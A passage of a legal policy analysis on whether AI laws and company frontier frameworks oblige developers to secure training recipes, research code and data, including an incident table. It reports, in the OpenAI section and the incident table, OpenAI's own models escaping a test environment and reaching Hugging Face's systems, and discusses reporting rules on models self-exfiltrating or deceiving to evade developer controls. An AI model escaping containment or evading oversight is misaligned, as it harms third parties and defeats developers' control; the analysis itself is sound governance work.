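*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* argues that the AI Act's focus on high-risk systems matters less because other EU cybersecurity law already covers them. This is only partly true for the example developer's infrastructure. NIS2 does not count a data centre that a company runs for its own purposes as a data-centre service. The developer might still come under NIS2 if selling access to Model A counted as a cloud service, but a building used only to train the developer's own models would probably remain outside it.

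## Locating algorithmic secrets, research code and training data in the law

The example developer's training recipe could save a rival about $1.3 billion on a single run. None of the four laws explicitly requires the developer to protect the recipe or its research code. The laws address training data a little more, mainly because an attacker who alters it can damage the model.

### Trade secrets in the state acts

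The state acts mention trade secrets mostly to let developers redact them from the documents they publish. If a description of the controls on Model B's weights would reveal part of the recipe, the example developer could redact those lines.

Other provisions bind public officials. Under the California Legislature's act, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, must leave out of its annual report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. Officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before they pass an incident report to another part of government. When a company submits a summary of the risks of using its models internally, the office must protect it from unauthorised access and restrict it to staff with a specific need to know. The limits that the Illinois General Assembly lets a developer place on its auditor serve partly the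 same purpose.

All of these rules concern information that the company publishes or shows to someone else. The example developer could keep the recipe on an internal page that every contractor can read without breaking any of them. It would break the state acts only if its own framework had promised tighter control.

The acts' statements of purpose explain why the legislatures acted but do not themselves create a duty. An Attorney General might still cite them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" when they develop and deploy frontier models, and California's findings contain nearly the same sentence. Due care could arguably include guarding a method that would help a reckless competitor.

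The California and Illinois acts cover trade secrets in one way, as property that a model might steal. A risk can count as catastrophic under either act if a frontier model, acting without meaningful human oversight, could commit a theft that causes $1 billion in property damage or loss. Both acts define property to include intangible property, which would ordinarily include a trade secret. Suppose Model B, running unsupervised, could break into a competitor's network and copy a recipe worth $2 billion. If that risk was foreseeable and material, the example developer's framework would have to address it. The competitor would still have its recipe, so a court would need to decide whether losing exclusive control of a secret counts as damage or loss. The definition of catastrophic risk would not apply if a human hacker stole the example developer's own recipe.

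### The wording of recital 115

The AI Act's clearest mention of algorithms and data sets as assets to secure is in *Recital 115*. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain its purpose. Recital 115 repeats the duty in Article 55 to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, then lists threats for providers to consider, including accidental leaks of the model, unauthorised releases, ways around safety measures, cyberattacks and model theft. It says that protection "could be facilitated by securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", and suggests doing so through security policies, technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access, appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

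Under the recital, providers "should" protect the model and its infrastructure, but securing algorithms and data sets only "could" help with "that protection". The recital therefore treats algorithms and data sets as means of protecting something else. It also leaves "algorithms" undefined, so the word could refer to the program that runs the model, the model's architecture or a training method.

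Stronger wording in the recital would not have created a duty either, because the EU's Court of Justice has held, for example in *Nilsson* (1998), that recitals have no binding legal force. A recital cannot justify departing from an article or interpreting it against its wording. But it can help a court choose between plausible readings of an unclear term, such as "adequate" in Article 55.

Suppose a thief copies the example developer's training code, finds in it a password for the storage system that holds Model A, and takes the weights. The Commission could cite the recital to argue that adequate protection of Model A included securing the code. If the thief instead copied the recipe from a research document and learned nothing that would help them reach the model, that argument would fail. The theft would have harmed neither the model nor its infrastructure, the two items Article 55 names,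 and a recital cannot add a third.

Training data falls somewhere between these cases. Altering the data can change the model, so protecting the model arguably includes keeping the data intact. Recital 76 treats data this way for high-risk systems. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76* gives data poisoning as its example of an attack that uses training data sets. The recital also mentions membership inference, in which an attacker queries a finished model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. This can expose private information without anyone breaking into the company's data storage.

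Copying the data does not alter the model. A thief who took the example developer's private training environments could save a competitor months of work without taking or altering anything that Article 55 mentions.

### What the EU Code protects

The EU AI Office's Code does not turn the recital's suggestion into a specific measure. Its security appendix has no entry for algorithms, and its only entry for training data is the check for tampering. General controls on the company's network would make algorithmic secrets harder to reach, but the appendix sets no standard for research code.

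The Code's glossary goes slightly further by defining the exfiltration of model weights as access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, but it does not explain what the associated assets are. They plausibly include the architecture and code needed to run Model A. The recipe is less likely to qualify, because the company uses it to train many models and nobody needs it to run any of them. The definition affects the Code's incident reports but adds nothing to its list of security measures.

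The Code's Transparency chapter contains the nearest thing to a security duty for written methods. Companies that sign it commit to documenting their models and ensuring the "quality, security, and integrity" of the documentation. Annex XI of the AI Act requires the documentation to cover training methods, key design choices and the data used, so it could include part of the training recipe. But the detailed measure calls only for protection from "unintended alterations" and encourages companies to follow established technical standards. A company could meet it by preventing unauthorised edits, even if too many employees could read the file. The measure also covers only the documentation, not the training code or researchers' notes.

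### What companies tell the AI Office

The Code's Safety and Security chapter focuses more on informing regulators about new methods than on protecting those methods from theft. Before launching a model, a company should send the AI Office a Model Report. The table shows what the office can learn about the company's methods.

| Information | Detail | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training method and training data | High-level description | In the Model Report |
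| Techniques and assets planned for the next six months | High-level description | In the Model Report |
| New scaling laws, which relate resources such as computing to performance | Description, if it helps explain a material change in systemic risk | In the Model Report |
| New architectures that materially improve efficiency or ability | Summary, on the same condition | In the Model Report |
| Techniques that make distributed training more efficient or feasible | Description, on the same condition | In the Model Report |
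| Architecture | Detailed description | On request |

The example developer would have to mention its recipe at a high level, because the recipe is part of the training method. It might also have to explain the recipe as a material change in systemic risk, since a method that cuts computing needs to a third makes dangerous models cheaper to train. The Code's example of a training technique covers only distributed training, which spreads a run across many machines, but the listed items are only examples. The developer could probably report that a new way of ordering its data saves two-thirds of the computing, without including the settings a competitor would need to copy it.

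Summaries for the public can leave out sensitive commercial information. But the company cannot remove trade secrets from the version it gives the AI Office, because the Code allows redactions there only if national security laws require them. The AI Office may therefore hold descriptions of unpublished methods from several leading developers, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The Commission therefore has an express duty to protect its summary of a developer's training methods, but the developer has no equivalent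 duty to protect the methods themselves.

Under Recital 167 of the AI Act, "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation" should respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in carrying out their tasks. This does not close the gap, because the example developer did not obtain its recipe by applying the AI Act.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act sends sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Authorities receive one set of information and companies that build on a model receive another, while the public receives a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The law therefore makes developers somewhat more open about their data than about their methods. In the summary, a company can describe its data sources without publishing the filtered dataset itself.

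Outside evaluators may also need some of the company's training data to test a model properly. Under the Code, they must have suitable information security and, if they need access to commercially confidential information, agree to protect it.

Confidentiality also has limits. In a 2024 competition case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court held that disclosure of trade secrets had to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate", according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The court weighed the investigation's needs against the constitutional protection of commercial confidentiality. The ruling does not bind the EU's courts, but they could take a similar approach if the AI Office wanted to share details of a developer's training recipe during an investigation.

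### Training data that contains personal information

Other laws require companies to secure some training data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised disclosure. If the example developer trains on conversations between Model A and its European customers, it has to secure those conversations. New York's SHIELD Act requires reasonable safeguards for certain private information about the state's residents, such as social security numbers.

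These duties depend on whether the data identifies people, regardless of its value in training a model. A training environment in which a model repairs an invented program might be worth millions of dollars to a competitor, but the duties do not cover it because it contains no personal data. Contracts can fill part of this gap. For example, a publisher might license its archive to the company on condition that the company stores it securely, but normally only the publisher could enforce that condition.

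### How trade-secret law works

Trade-secret law is the main legal protection for algorithmic secrets. It lets the owner sue a thief, but it does not require the owner to keep the secret. The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets two conditions for protection. The information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted the same year, has very similar conditions.

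Suppose an engineer copies the recipe to a personal drive and takes it to a rival. To win a case under the federal act, the example developer would have to do the following.

1. Show that the recipe is valuable because it is secret. Its savings on a large training run would be good evidence.
2. Show that it took reasonable measures, such as restricting access, keeping logs and having staff sign confidentiality agreements.
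3. Show that the engineer or the rival acquired, disclosed or used the recipe wrongfully. Theft and breach of a duty of secrecy both count. The rival is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, where the recipe came from.
4. Ask for a remedy. A court can order the rival to stop using the recipe and pay for the company's losses and its own unjust gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount.

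Suppose the company had let hundreds of contractors read the recipe without signing confidentiality agreements. It would probably fail the second step and lose its claim, but nobody could fine it under the trade-secret act for being careless. No regulator inspects the measures in advance, and a member of the public harmed by the rival's model could not use the act to sue the company for leaving the recipe exposed. The condition gives the company a commercial reason to protect its secrets, but the company can choose to accept the loss.

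"Reasonable" protection also falls well short of what would stop a capable intelligence service. A court looks at what a sensible business would do in the circumstances, so a company can win its case even though the thief got past its defences, but by then the secret is out. A judgment is also of little use against a foreign government or a company with no assets within the court's reach. Prosecutors can charge people who steal trade secrets, and theft that benefits a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, but these penalties, like civil judgments, apply to the thief.

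Trade secret law allows competitors to discover an algorithmic secret independently or work it out from a product they acquired lawfully. An engineer can also take general skills and experience to a new job, and a federal court cannot use the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 to stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. Copyright prohibits competitors from copying the text of the research code but does not protect the underlying method. The owner can also give up the secret by publishing it, as DeepSeek did with many of its methods.

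### US export controls

Export controls restrict where a company may send its technology. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have required licences to send some model weights abroad. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not the methods used to train them. Models A and B would have qualified, but Model C would not, because its weights are public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

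More general export rules could still affect the recipe, because they cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But when the department abandoned the weights rule, its control list had no separate entry for methods of training language models. The example developer could therefore generally share the recipe with foreign staff without a licence. It would still need a licence to send the recipe to an embargoed country or an organisation on the Entity List, and for some military uses.

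These export rules exclude published information, so the company could publish the whole recipe in a research paper. They are also a poor substitute for a security duty, because they could give the company a reason to control access but would not set a general standard for resisting theft. If a hacker in another country broke in and copied the recipe, the hacker would normally be responsible for the export.

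### What a lead in methods is worth

The best-known case for adding algorithmic secrets to the list of protected assets comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that American developers were inventing the methods behind much more powerful systems while their security was weak, so guarding the weights of those later systems might come too late. He estimated that keeping these methods secret could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times a competitor's computing power.

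The example recipe is worth less than this, but the savings are still large. Consider a model that would take 3×10^26 operations by ordinary methods:

3×10^26 ÷ 3 = 10^26

At the prices used earlier, the recipe cuts the cost from about $670 million to $220 million. It could also take the rival's model outside the state acts, which apply only above 10^26 operations. With exactly 10^26, the rival could match a model trained with three times the computing, and the weights clause would not cover the rival's model. Stealing a method can therefore weaken a law that uses computing as a measure of danger.

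The value of the lead also depends on how quickly everyone else improves. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

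In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much higher gain, 16 to 60 times a year. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given level of ability with the least training so far. His estimate includes improvements made after pre-training, which Epoch's study largely left out. Scher called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Some of the gain may come from distilling stronger models.

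If the whole industry improves by a factor of *g* each year, matching a threefold advantage takes 12 × log 3 ÷ log *g* months.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to match the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | About 13 months |
| Scher, low estimate | 16 times | About 5 months |
| Scher, high estimate | 60 times | About 3 months |

Faster progress makes each secret become obsolete sooner. But a developer may also produce more secrets each year as a result, so a spy with continuing access could gain much more than one who steals a single recipe. The calculation assumes that the rival benefits fully from general progress, which may not be true if the best methods stay private. It also treats the recipe as separate from that progress, although a rival could combine the two.

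A later study makes these averages harder to apply to a single method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the lost efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Further experiments suggested that much of the rest came from methods whose benefits grow with scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The example recipe might therefore save a small laboratory very little computing, even if it saved a well-equipped rival two-thirds.

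Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so other developers could use the largest gain in that study without stealing a secret. Supporters of a duty to protect such secrets can answer that leading American developers now publish much less about their methods, and that the next comparable advance might stay private. This is plausible, but past efficiency gains alone do not show how much of a developer's current lead comes from secrets.

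### Whether a safety duty should cover methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noted that ideas can leak through a single phone call. Engineers will also remember many ideas when they change jobs, and this movement of knowledge has benefits. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology industry around Boston. A duty that made companies responsible for everything former staff remembered could undermine the freedom to work for competitors.

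Supporters could reply that even an imperfect duty would help. An engineer may remember the main idea of the recipe but forget the hundreds of settings, failed experiments and lines of code that make it work, so protecting those records could delay a rival by months even if the idea spread. However, the delay improves public safety only if somebody uses it well, for example to test dangerous models more carefully. The public might gain little if the leading developer simply raced ahead.

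The information is also difficult to define. A model's weights are a known set of numbers, but a new method may begin as a suggestion in a meeting and become valuable only after several experiments. Trade-secret law allows the secret to be defined after a theft. In California, for example, a company that sues must identify its secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand related evidence from the other side. A security duty would have to define the information before any theft, so that the company knew what to protect.

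A narrow duty would reduce this problem. The EU Code already asks companies to identify new architectures that "materially improve" efficiency or ability, so regulators expect developers to recognise at least some important advances. A legislature could use a similar test to require security for the written details of those methods. Early ideas would be harder to cover, because a company might not learn that a method was worth protecting until dozens of people had discussed it.

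The burden on research is the strongest reason for caution. Researchers improve methods by comparing results, and a rule that divided them into small groups could slow useful work or hide mistakes. Outside researchers would also find it harder to check a developer's safety claims. Aschenbrenner accepts that security measures might slow research by around 10%. He argues that a single company has little reason to accept this slowdown while its competitors move faster, but that the country would benefit if every company did. His argument depends on the measures working. If rivals discovered the same methods within three months anyway, the public would get little benefit in return for slower research.

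A duty could preserve openness by following the weights clause, which lets the company decide whom to authorise. The example developer could still publish its recipe or share it with a university or another company, and would have to protect it only while it chose to keep it secret. The law would also need to preserve employees' right to report dangers to the authorities. California's act already bars contracts that prevent safety staff from making certain reports to the Attorney General, and the federal trade-secret act protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to the government to report a suspected crime.

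Even under this version, a company could avoid the duty by publishing a dangerous method. It could avoid the weights clause in the same way, but publishing weights gives up a product. A company would lose less by publishing a method if it still had the chips and engineers to use it better than anyone else. A legislature that wanted to prevent dangerous methods from spreading at all would have to restrict publication too, which would burden research much more.

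The evidence supports a narrow duty better than a broad one. There is good reason to think some methods are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less evidence of how often competitors succeed by stealing them. For the example developer, a narrow duty could cover the recipe's code, settings and experimental records, and restrict who can copy them. Engineers would still be free to discuss general ideas and change jobs.

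## Checking what a developer's own framework adds

A large developer must comply with its own frontier AI framework, so a promise in the framework can create a legal duty to protect assets that the weights clause leaves out. If the example developer promised to protect its training recipe, California could seek a penalty for a breach of that promise even if no weights were at risk.

There is a limit to what a company can add, because the California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The example developer could argue that it had promised to guard the recipe only to protect its profits, so the promise was never legally part of the framework. An Attorney General would have a good answer if the company had explained that a thief could use the recipe to train dangerous models cheaply. The act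 also requires courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes. A promise to protect customers' billing records would be harder to enforce, because leaked billing records would rarely contribute to a catastrophe.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two documents on severe risks. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, applies parts of it to specific legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). Only the Frontier Governance Framework is the company's framework under the California act.

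The security section of that framework describes a programme to protect "critical assets, including model weights, training data, and customer data" from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise. This is wider than the weights clause because it adds training data and refers to model weights in general, not only unreleased ones. If the example developer adopted the same sentence, it would cover Model A on either reading of "unreleased". It would also help against an intruder who ran Model B in place, because that is arguably unauthorised access. The recipe is less clearly covered, because "including" allows for other critical assets but the company could reply that it had never classed the recipe as one.

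The specific measures OpenAI lists cover less than the sentence that introduces them. They are encryption, monitoring and multi-party approval for unreleased weights, and access controls and inspections for the "hosting infrastructure". OpenAI lists no measure specifically for training data, although it describes the list as non-exhaustive. None of the measures depends on how capable a model is.

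OpenAI's framework also covers more models than California requires, because it includes those with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. If the example developer's framework had the same scope, its promises would extend to student model S, which the weights clause leaves out. California might still have trouble enforcing those promises for S, because California's act requires a framework only for frontier models. The company could argue that it had included smaller models only to satisfy the European Commission.

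In the introduction, OpenAI says it applies its processes for assessing and mitigating risk to models it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. If that limit extended to security, a model like Model B would lose most of its protection. This reading is unlikely, since the security section has a heading on unreleased weights, but OpenAI could easily have ruled it out.

In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced further protections outside this framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and new barriers between research computers and the internet. The strictest rules apply to work involving cyber models or Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also expanded its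 monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. These measures protect research infrastructure much more specifically than the May framework does. OpenAI planned to include them in a new version of the Preparedness Framework, which it was already rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unless OpenAI also adds them to its legal framework, California will have difficulty treating them as binding promises.

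### Anthropic

Anthropic separates its voluntary policy from its legal framework even more clearly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is a "voluntary framework", and the company addresses legal requirements that differ from the policy in separate documents. For the California act, that document is the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. Anthropic's announcement of the framework mentioned no asset except model weights. A later summary, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks the framework covers but describes the protected asset in the same words.

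The voluntary policy also concentrates on weights. It mainly addresses "theft of model weights" and the unauthorised modification of models, and it bases protections on what a model can do. The first threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. For models that can do this, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on the protections of its third AI Safety Level (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the purpose of the security measures as preventing anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights. The company first applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

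The weights clause has no such threshold. It covers the unreleased weights of any frontier model, even one with no dangerous abilities. If the example developer copied Anthropic's thresholds into its legal framework, it would also have to describe how it protected frontier models below the first threshold.

Anthropic has also proposed protecting algorithmic secrets. A 2024 description of its plans for ASL-3, which Anthropic (2026) reproduces in its history of the policy, included restricting staff access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (settings such as the learning rate) and monitoring access to "high value IP". These measures would plainly cover the example developer's recipe, but Anthropic called the descriptions "non-binding". The current policy mentions training methods mainly as information that the company may redact from its published reports.

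| | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic: ASL-3 plans, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Framework under the California act | Voluntary | Non-binding |
| Weights | Named | Named | Named |
| Derivative models | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Infrastructure | Named | Not named | Named |
| Algorithmic secrets | Not named | Not named as an asset to secure | Named |
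| Training data | Named, with no specific measure | Only in a plan to check for unsuitable data | Not named |
| Where protection begins | No capability level | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 capability thresholds |

The silence on derivative models probably matters little, because a promise to protect "model weights" would also cover the fine-tuned version of Model A.

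### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It treats the security of model weights as a common element. The companies described what they protected quite differently in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) focused on exfiltration of "model weights" and tied the level of security to the model's capabilities. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1) promised protection against "hacking or exfiltration" for its riskier models without listing specific assets. xAI's Risk Management Framework referred to "critical model information".

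xAI's phrase is the broadest of the three and could include a model's architecture and the code needed to run it. It is also the least certain. The example developer could argue that its recipe was information about training in general, not about any one model. A short list of named assets would give a regulator less to argue about, even if it covered less.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) dates these versions to between July and September 2025, before the California act took effect. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all three companies had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. A company must comply with its current framework, so the 2025 wording is a poor guide to what any of the three must do today.

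### Telling a binding promise from a statement of aims

Whether a commitment is binding can depend on which document it appears in. An Attorney General might argue that a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks meets the legal definition of a framework, whatever the company calls it. That argument would probably fail if the company had published a separate document that covered all ten required matters and was identified as its framework.

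Voluntary documents still have some legal weight. California prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk, whether in its framework or elsewhere. If the example developer claimed in a blog post that it encrypted all of Model B's weights, knowing that it did not, the state could seek a penalty. But if it did encrypt them and stopped a year later, the post would have been true when published, so the company would face much less legal risk than if it had made the same promise in its framework.

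How much a statement commits a developer to also depends on its verb. OpenAI's statement that model weights "are protected through encryption" describes a current practice, which an investigator could check. Its statement that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access to model parameters commits it to very little, because it complies whether or not it keeps logs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes "the kinds of safeguards we expect to need", which is a forecast. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments".

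Some firm-sounding promises give the developer an alternative. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its regular risk reports, it promises either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, so it could weaken a safeguard and still keep its promise by reporting the change. Other promises are conditional. Meta's 2025 framework promised security for its most dangerous models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so the company could have defended a gap by citing the cost of closing it.

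If the example developer wrote only that it "aims to safeguard its research", nobody could easily prove a breach. If it extended its two-approval rule for Model B's weights to the recipe's code, an investigator could check whether it had followed the rule.

### What happens when a company narrows its framework

The example developer could later decide that guarding the recipe was slowing its research, and remove the promise. If the change was material, the developer would have 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The California act sets no test for the justification, so saying that researchers were losing too much time might be enough, provided it was true.

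The deadline for publishing a change runs from the date of the change, so the public may learn of it up to 30 days late. Suppose the company removes the promise and opens the recipe to all its staff on 1 March 2027, a contractor copies the recipe on 10 March, and the company publishes the new text on 31 March. The company would argue that the new framework already applied when the contractor copied the recipe. California could reply that the company had to comply with its published framework, which still contained the promise. The act doesn't settle the point, so a careful company would publish the new text before relaxing the controls. Anthropic's rule for its voluntary policy is stricter than the law, requiring the company to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect.

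The act doesn't define a material change either. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security was meant to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company called this a minor revision, and it had no legal duty to justify it, because the policy was voluntary and the California act was not yet law. In a framework required by law, the same edit would probably be material, because it removes a group of possible thieves without changing the list of assets. It would also be hard to reconcile with the weights clause, which expressly covers "internal" parties.

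A company can't use the 30-day rule to escape every duty. Removing a promise does not excuse earlier breaches of it, and the framework must always cover the ten matters in the act. The example developer could therefore drop its promises to protect the recipe, its training data and its data centre, but it must still cover the security of unreleased weights. Developers may revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although most of the revisions did not concern security.

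### Whether developers should set their own scope

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that the California act holds developers to their own commitments but argued that it does not require those commitments to be sufficient. A company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant, the group said, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing an updated policy. The group added that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

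The "essentially nothing" example is slightly overstated for weights. The act requires a company to describe its practices "to secure" them, which would be difficult if it had none. The criticism is fully justified for the recipe, because a company can leave the recipe out without explanation.

Supporters of the California act reply that it makes companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, a point eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* attributes to Senator Wiener. Anthropic argued that companies could no longer quietly abandon such commitments as competition intensified. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the act as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". On this view, published frameworks would help legislators learn which practices work before they require any. There is also a political argument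 for modest laws, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice had passed.

The penalties for false statements give this reply some force. A company that promised to protect training data and then lied about doing so would risk a penalty for the lie as well as for the broken promise. But the legislature weakened these penalties before passing the bill by adding the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith and cutting the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

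The Illinois audits better address the complaint about verification, because Illinois will not have to rely entirely on leaks and suspicion. Neither the audits nor the false-statement rule addresses the complaint about scope, since both start from what the company chose to put in its framework.

Early evidence on how companies use their freedom is mixed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, concluded in July 2026 that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority. Yet OpenAI included training data and hosting infrastructure in its legal framework when California required neither, so companies evidently do not always choose the narrowest list they can defend. But OpenAI could delete both items at any time, and would then have 30 days to publish its reasons.

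## Testing the laws against recorded attacks

The example developer can promise to protect more than the weights clause requires, and past incidents can help it decide which promises are worth making. There is good public evidence of seven incidents since 2022 in which someone took or gained access to an AI company's assets. Only one involved copied weights, and none of the four laws would require a developer to protect those weights today, because the model was too small.

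### Seven incidents since 2022

| Date | Who | Route | What they took or reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Uploads from Google's network to a personal account | Designs for chips, networks and data-centre software | Strong: a jury's verdict of theft, now under appeal |
| Early 2023 | Unknown hacker | OpenAI's internal messaging system | Staff discussions of how its models work | Moderate: two unnamed sources |
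| Early 2023 | Unknown person | Copies that Meta gave to approved researchers | Weights of LLaMA, a language model | Strong on the leak, weak on who did it |
| March 2026 | TeamPCP and perhaps Lapsus$, two hacking groups | Malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library | Data held by Mercor, a supplier of training data | Strong on the breach, weak on the contents |
| April 2026 | Members of a private online forum | A vendor's computer systems | Use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Moderate: one news report, with a demonstration |
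| May 2026 | TeamPCP | Malicious code in TanStack, another free library | Credentials from OpenAI's code repositories | Good, but only from OpenAI's own statement |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Escape from a test environment | Systems belonging to Hugging Face | Strong: OpenAI acknowledged it |

The table omits lawsuits in which AI companies accuse each other of stealing trade secrets, because a complaint is only an allegation. It also omits two mistakes by Anthropic, because they were not attacks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database before announcing the model. An incident database entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (OECD, 2026), reports that Anthropic also exposed some of its source code.

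### When a developer must report a loss

The state acts require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature lists four kinds, and the other two states use the same list.

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
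4. A frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

Theft of designs, code or training data could normally count only under the second item, after a frontier model had contributed to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) excludes a fall in the value of equity from property damage. If news of a stolen recipe cut the example developer's market value by $2 billion, that loss would not make the theft reportable.

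Suppose a thief copies Model B on 1 March and the company finds out on 10 March. Nobody has been hurt, so the company doesn't have to report the theft to any of the states. In August, the thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The theft has now resulted in a death, so once the company learns of the connection, it has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But the company may never learn of the connection, because the attack doesn't necessarily reveal which model the thief used.

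Under a faster rule in all three acts, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule would not have helped the hospital, because a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident. The deadline would not apply even if the company knew in July what the thief was planning.

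The public will learn little from the reports developers file, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. New York's new office will send anonymised totals to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028. Illinois's emergency management agency will have a similar task from 2029.

The EU AI Office's Code requires reports in a wider range of cases. Under Commitment 9, the deadline for a company's first report depends on what its model's involvement led to.

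| Result | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company should then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the thief had copied Model A instead of Model B on 1 March, the company's first report would have been due on 15 March, five months before anyone was hurt.

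It is unclear how this rule applies to theft because, as with sabotage by an intruder, the company's model may not have caused the breach. But the Code refers to "(self-)exfiltration", and the brackets suggest that the term covers theft by a human as well as escape by the model.

The bigger doubt is whether a theft with no further consequences counts as a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property, and does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. A company could therefore argue that such a theft does not qualify. Meta and other companies that have not signed the Code could make this argument more easily.

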